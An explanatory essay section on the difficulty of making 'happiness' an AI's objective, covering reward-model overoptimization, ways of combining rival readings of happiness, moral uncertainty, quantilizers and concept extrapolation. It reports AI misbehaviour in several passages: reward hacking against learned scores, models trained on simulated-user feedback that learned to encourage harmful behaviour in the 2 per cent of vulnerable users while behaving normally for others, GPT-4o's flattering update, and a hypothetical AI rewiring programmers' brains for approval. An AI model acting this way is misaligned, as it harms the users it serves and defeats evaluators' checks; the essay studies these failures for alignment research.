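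Loosemore recounts an old dispute about an imagined AI whose goal came from a neural network trained to recognize smiling faces. Yudkowsky, who proposed the example, argued that the AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, since even a million training examples wouldn't guarantee that the network rejects them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an AI able to take over the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human being. Both can be right, because the AI as a whole may be able to make that distinction even if the network that scores its plans can't.

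Loosemore sides with Hibbard, arguing that the scenarios presuppose a rigid, logic-based AI that treats its conclusions as certain, even though it must have information showing that its reasoning can go wrong. In the alternative he describes, many weak constraints jointly shape both thought and motivation, so no single definition can control the system's behavior. Language models are much closer to this design, which makes his argument more relevant now than in 2014. However, developers can still attach a rigid score to a flexible model, which is roughly what they do when they train it to maximize a score.

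He also asks why an AI that is supposed to check its plans with its programmers would rewire their brains before asking. If the AI is designed to maximize their approval, rewiring their brains is a very effective way to do that. Requiring the AI to get approval from the programmers as they are now before it does anything rules this out.

Suppose a language model wrongly approves one bad plan in every 100,000 it evaluates. A person who shows it 100 plans will probably never see such an error, but a system that searches 10 million will find about 100. If one of those bad plans scores higher on "happiness" than every good plan, the search will select it.

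### Does understanding what people mean solve the problem?

Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models have solved much of what once looked difficult about specifying what people want. Writers at MIRI had warned that human wishes are too complicated to specify. In one of their examples, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the wish comes true but she does not survive. Barnett argues that GPT-4 would understand what the person wanted. It can also report its judgement in plain words, so developers could ask a later model whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". By "adequate" he means about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

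Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part is getting a value into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. In his 2024 preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he likewise writes that the complexity of human values matters because of what an AI has to be made to want, not what it can understand. Access to good judgement doesn't ensure that a system acts on it. A critic of Barnett's essay pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good.

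Barnett's defenders reasonably answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the plan. One commenter also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about our preferences in some sense, but asked whether this would still be true under much more optimization pressure.

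Even if Barnett is right, people's disagreements about happiness pose a further difficulty. A function as good as an ordinary person's judgement will be reliable where ordinary people agree. They agree that the jars are terrible, so it should catch the crudest failures, especially if developers ask whether an outcome is good and not just whether people in it are happy. But Weijers's surveys found that people disagree about the experience machine, and an optimizer may reach many cases like it. No answer about the machine could match everyone's judgement, so a system that has to give one will favour some people's conception of happiness over others'.

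### Experiments on learned scores

Developers already train models to maximize learned scores, although these scores seldom measure happiness. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it predicts which answer they would prefer, and then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. This score is closest to the desire reading of the four, but it covers only what a rater wanted from one answer.

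In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what happens when answers are optimized too far against a learned score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences and called its ratings the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Increasing the size of the smaller models or giving them more training data delayed the fall.

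One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. They measure how far this moves the output from the original model's by d, the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, and found that the gold score roughly follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is the best of about 148 answers. The best of 1,000 gets about 0.95, and the best of 24 million gets 0.

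Two jointly normal measures with a positive correlation would not produce this fall, because r·x keeps rising with x. So even a search through ordinary text can take a learned score outside the jointly normal case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, describes the same rise and fall and proposes choosing the amount of search to stop near the peak. To find the peak, however, developers need an independent measure of what they want.

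Other recent evidence concerns users' approval, which is closer to happiness. In experiments presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In simulated therapy conversations, models learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to pick them out and behaved normally with the rest, so a test on typical users could easily have missed the problem.

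Something similar happened to a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so it is less clear how much the ratings contributed. But users presumably enjoyed many of the flattering answers they rewarded, whether or not the answers were good for them.

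None of these experiments compared the four readings of happiness, but a fairly simple one could. A model would write 10,000 plans for improving life in a care home, and the experimenter would score them with a fixed measure such as the "happy" vector. The experimenter would then select the highest-scoring plan from each of many random samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 plans, and from all 10,000. People who don't know the scores would judge how each selected plan would affect the residents' feelings, their satisfaction with life, the fulfilment of their desires, and their friendships and activities. If the ratings for feelings kept rising as the samples grew while those for friendships and activities levelled off or fell, the score would be tracking pleasure at the expense of flourishing. Repeating the selection with the whole model's judgement in place of the vector would show how much the model's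 wider understanding helps.

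## Combining the readings or leaving the choice open

A system that searches extremely hard for whatever maximizes one reading of happiness can do very badly by the others. Developers who don't want to rely on a single reading could combine the scores, weight each reading by how likely it is to be right, limit how hard the system searches, or have it ask people. Each approach has drawbacks, and one example shows most of them.

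Suppose a system has to make the people of a town happier and has narrowed its options to five plans. The plans' scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Pleasure | Life satisfaction | Desire | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant drugged pleasure | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Lowered standards | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Every request granted | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Imposed self-improvement | 4 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
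| Moderate gains in everything | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A system that maximized only pleasure would choose the drug, and one that maximized only satisfaction would lower people's standards. One that maximized only the fulfillment of desires would grant every request, and one that maximized only flourishing would impose self-improvement. None of these systems would choose the plan with moderate gains, although it ranks second or joint second on every reading.

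### Sums, lowest scores and geometric means

The obvious compromise is to add the four scores, perhaps with different weights. A more cautious rule is to judge each plan by its lowest score. Using the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) is somewhere between the two.

| Plan | Sum | Sum, pleasure counted three times | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
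| Constant drugged pleasure | 19 | 39 | 1 | 3.31 |
| Lowered standards | 21 | 31 | 2 | 4.47 |
| Every request granted | 26 | 38 | 4 | 6.16 |
| Imposed self-improvement | 22 | 30 | 3 | 4.95 |
| Moderate gains | 24 | 36 | 6 | 6.00 |

The equal-weight sum ranks granting every request first, and the geometric mean does too, by a narrow margin. Tripling the weight on pleasure puts the drug first by one point. Only the lowest-score rule ranks moderate gains first.

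Adding the scores assumes that a point on one reading is worth a point on any other. Granting every request beats moderate gains because its 4 extra points for desire outweigh the 2 points it loses on flourishing. Where each scale starts doesn't affect the ranking, since adding 5 to every plan's flourishing score would raise all the totals equally. But changing the units can affect it, and the drug takes the lead once a point of pleasure counts for more than 2.75 points on any other reading. Developers can't use a questionnaire to find out how much pleasure is worth a friendship.

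The lowest-score rule allows no trade-offs. It would rank moderate gains above a plan that scored 10 on three readings and 5 on the other, which seems far too cautious. It also works only if a 4 for flourishing is worse than a 6 for pleasure. If every flourishing score were 2 points higher, granting every request would tie with moderate gains.

With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Units no longer matter, because tripling every plan's pleasure score multiplies all the means by the same amount, but the zero point still matters. If developers subtract 1 from every flourishing score, granted requests and moderate gains tie, and if they subtract 2, moderate gains win. The drug's flourishing score is then −1, so its geometric mean is undefined. Developers would have to decide what counts as no flourishing at all, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle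 that.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean in this way. It scores 28 language models' answers to 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning, health, finances, and faith. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of factual questions answered correctly, a rating of free-text answers to questions about that dimension, and a rating of free-text answers to other questions that happened to touch on it. Other language models give both ratings. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

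Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area couldn't mask weakness in another. A score near zero does lower this mean sharply, but a moderately weak score can have little effect. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72, although it scored only 43 on faith. Its other six scores were between 66 and 88, and the ordinary average of all seven is about 73.

The choice of dimensions made more difference. The benchmark's framework comes from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, who regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a dimension, and without it o3 would have scored about 78.

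Hilliard and colleagues also had to choose a zero point. Their rubric for free-text answers runs from −103 to 32.5, and they set every negative score to 0, so a harmful answer counts the same as a useless one. Because feeling happy and being satisfied with life share a dimension, the benchmark couldn't detect a model that sacrificed one for the other. No dimension covers getting what one wants. The benchmark grades advice, and they acknowledge that only a study over time could show whether people flourish by following it.

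*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes making flourishing metrics a criterion of success for AI, with proxy indicators that developers could track in real time. The main worry is that an optimizer can exploit a fixed indicator, no matter how many dimensions it has.

### If one reading is simply correct

Someone who thinks one reading is correct will see no point in averaging it with three they think are wrong. If happiness is pleasure, for example, granting every request gives people a happiness score of 6 when they could have had 10.

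A defender of the pleasure reading would have to show that the system ought to produce pleasure, not just that "happy" refers to it. Reuter and colleagues' results suggest that English speakers mostly mean good feeling by the word, but people who ask for happiness may not want as much of it as possible whatever else they have to give up. Nearly all of Rowland's participants recommended reality to Boris even though he would be equally happy in the machine.

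Defending a single reading means explaining away its hard cases, and in this example each reading's hard case is the plan it selects. The hedonist has to argue that the drug only seems terrible, perhaps because people prefer the life they already have, and that this explanation still works when nobody has a life to give up. Defenders of the other readings have to make similar arguments about secretly lowered standards, implanted cravings and compulsory friendships. Some philosophers think they can do this, but they disagree about which reading can be defended this way.

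### Weighting each reading by its probability

Developers might agree that one reading is correct without knowing which. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is about the same problem with moral theories. A person gives each theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and works out how choiceworthy each option is according to each theory. The book recommends the option with the highest

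expected choiceworthiness = Σ credence × choiceworthiness

at least when the theories' scales are comparable. With a credence of 0.25 in each reading, granting every request scores 6.5 and moderate gains score 6. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted sum, but the weights now express belief instead of importance. If the other three readings share the remaining credence equally, the drug wins once the credence in pleasure passes about 0.48. So a hedonist who accepts this approach, and these scores, doesn't need to be anywhere near certain.

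Following whichever reading seems most likely would be simpler, but the result would depend on how people count theories. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.40 in pleasure, 0.30 in satisfaction and 0.15 in each of the others. Pleasure is the most likely, so the system would choose the drug. But if the developer splits pleasure into hedonism and the emotional-state view, at 0.20 each, satisfaction becomes the most likely and the system would lower everyone's standards. Newberry and Ord (2021) make this objection in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using ten varieties of utilitarianism as their example.

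The policy also ignores compromises. In one of the book's examples, Susan thinks it 50 per cent likely that chimpanzee welfare matters morally. She has two options that are each permissible on a different view and extremely wrong on the other, and a compromise that is slightly wrong on both. The compromise seems the right choice, even though she is certain that another option is better.

Moderate gains are a compromise of this kind, but maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely selects them. They score highest for only about 1 per cent of the possible ways to divide credence among the four readings. For example, with credences of 0.40 in pleasure, 0.25 in satisfaction, 0.10 in desire and 0.25 in flourishing, they score 6 to the drug's 5.95. Newberry and Ord explain that the method exchanges points between theories at a constant rate, so a plan that is extreme on one theory can easily outscore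 a plan that is decent on all of them.

A deeper problem is that a 10 for pleasure may not matter as much as a 10 for flourishing. Developers could rescale each reading's scores so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 1. Granting every request then still wins, with a total of 1.87. But suppose someone adds a sixth plan that thwarts everything people ask for, with scores of (4, 5, −10, 1). Nobody would choose this plan, yet it widens the range of desire scores so much that lowered standards win with 1.98, ahead of moderate gains at 1.89 and granting every request at 1.87.

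Newberry and Ord report that others favour equalizing the theories' variances instead. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this method, like others that avoid comparing theories directly, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory.

Even with comparable scales, a theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice when developers give it little credence, a problem Newberry and Ord call fanaticism. For example, if developers have a credence of just 0.01 in a version of the pleasure reading that scores the drug at 10,000, that alone adds 100 to the drug's expected score.

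### A parliament of readings

Their alternative is an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery selecting something almost nobody wanted.

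Suppose each reading has 25 of the 100 delegates. Without a deal, each group votes for its favourite plan. Under one possible deal, the delegates cast 65 votes for moderate gains, 20 for lowered standards and 15 for the drug.

| Delegates for | Expected score without a deal | Expected score with the deal | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6.25 | 6.40 | 6 |
| Life satisfaction | 6.75 | 6.80 | 6 |
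| Desire | 4.75 | 5.00 | 6 |
| Flourishing | 4.25 | 4.45 | 6 |

All four groups expect to gain from the deal, so they have a reason to accept it, and the option with moderate gains wins. Higher stakes don't give a theory more delegates, which limits fanaticism. But the delegates for pleasure and satisfaction end up with less than they had expected to get without a deal, because they agreed to it under a false belief about the voting. Other deals may be possible, and the proposal doesn't specify which one the delegates would reach.

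Newberry and Ord's own main objection is that a parliament's preferences can be inconsistent. If three equal groups rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A system that settled such choices one at a time could make a series of decisions that every group considers worse than another available series. Letting the delegates decide everything at once would avoid this, but nobody could work out what they would decide.

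### Choosing at random from the good plans

All these rules still select the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposed weakening the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

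Her alternative is a quantilizer. It starts with fairly safe options, such as plans that people would propose, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Suppose the town's planners write 100 plans. One is the drug, 19 offer moderate gains, and 80 offer small improvements that score 3 on every reading. The system ranks them only by pleasure.

| Method | Chance of the drug | Expected pleasure | Expected flourishing |
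|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 1% | 3.64 | 3.55 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | 5% | 6.20 | 5.75 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 10% | 6.40 | 5.50 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 10 | 1 |

A quantilizer can raise a plan's chance of being chosen by a factor of at most 1/*q*. So if a random plan from the source has expected harm *c*, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most *c*/*q*. This bound holds even if the developers chose the wrong reading, which is the method's main advantage.

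However, the system gives up the best plans along with the worst. If pleasure is all that matters, the quantilizers forgo more than a third of the available pleasure. A 5 per cent chance of drugging a town is also not small, and across 20 towns the chance of drugging at least one would be 64 per cent. The guarantee also depends on the source of the plans. If they came from the system itself, the risk could be much larger, because plans to use the drug might not be rare among them.

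### Asking when the readings disagree

The system could ask a person which reading is right instead of weighing the readings itself. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues compared asking with averaging in a simple video game. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" were the same goal. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. Their method identified the two possible goals from unrewarded experience of new levels. One version then pursued the average of both goals, while another showed a person an image for each goal and the person picked the right one.

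| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both goals | 65.42% |
| One question to a person | 71.70% |

Averaging helped, and a single answer from the person helped about twice as much. However, unlike the standard agent, the agent that asked had also practised on the new levels. The method is a company's proprietary algorithm, so the result is hard to check. The game had only two candidate goals, and the person knew which was right.

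In the town, the system would have to choose its questions carefully. Asking people whether they prefer granted requests or moderate gains would help separate desire from flourishing, but not pleasure from satisfaction, because the two plans tie on both. The system would also have to notice that it needs to ask, which models can fail to do even when the ambiguity is much easier to see than in "make people happier". In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of robotic agents, one group of 964 failures covers cases where a model picked one plausible target of an ambiguous request without asking. For example, a model moved the wooden block on the right when the instruction didn't specify which of the two blocks on the table to move.

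*Moral Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values should affect a decision in the same way. But asking people reduces the first more than the second, since they can usually explain what they meant by "happier", while few can settle whether hedonism is true.

The best objection is that deferring to people's answers already favours the desire reading. If flourishing is what matters, people who have resigned themselves to deprivation will ask for too little. The townspeople will disagree, so the system will need a rule for combining their answers, and that rule will face the same problems of weights and scales. Each question also takes time, which limits how often a busy system can ask.

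### Extending the concept to new cases

As part of Armstrong's wider programme, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that nearly all human concepts refer to collections of correlated features, and that a label stops fitting well when those features no longer occur together. For example, people once defined death as the heart stopping, because unresponsiveness and decay always followed. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

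Happiness fits this description well. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong imagines an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits the training data is to produce such videos. But he believes that an AI with a good model of the world could also easily find the hypothesis that the goal is for actual people to be happy, and that developers could rule out the videos. He says he hasn't proven this. Even if he is right, happiness under that hypothesis means things like people's reactions and hormones, which is close to the pleasure reading, and choosing it over the videos wouldn't settle whether to choose the drug.

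Armstrong accepts that a concept can have several legitimate successors. The old idea of temperature, for instance, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. When a value has several successors, he suggests mixing them conservatively, such as by adding the logarithms of their scores. This gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, so in the town it would also lead to granting every request, and the result would still depend on the zero point.

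The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that two extrapolations can be direct opposites in a new situation, so that no outcome is good under both. Armstrong replies that the mix is a placeholder for a better method, and that an AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless people's preferences give some reason for it. This reply is reasonable for far-fetched reversals but helps less with happiness, because what people say and want supports all four readings.

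It is also hard to decide what counts as extrapolating well, since Armstrong grants that this judgement depends on values that must themselves be extrapolated. He thinks that no theory shows whether the task is possible, and that researchers will have to find out by experiment. His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. That took well over a century of argument, and the townspeople would need an answer much sooner.
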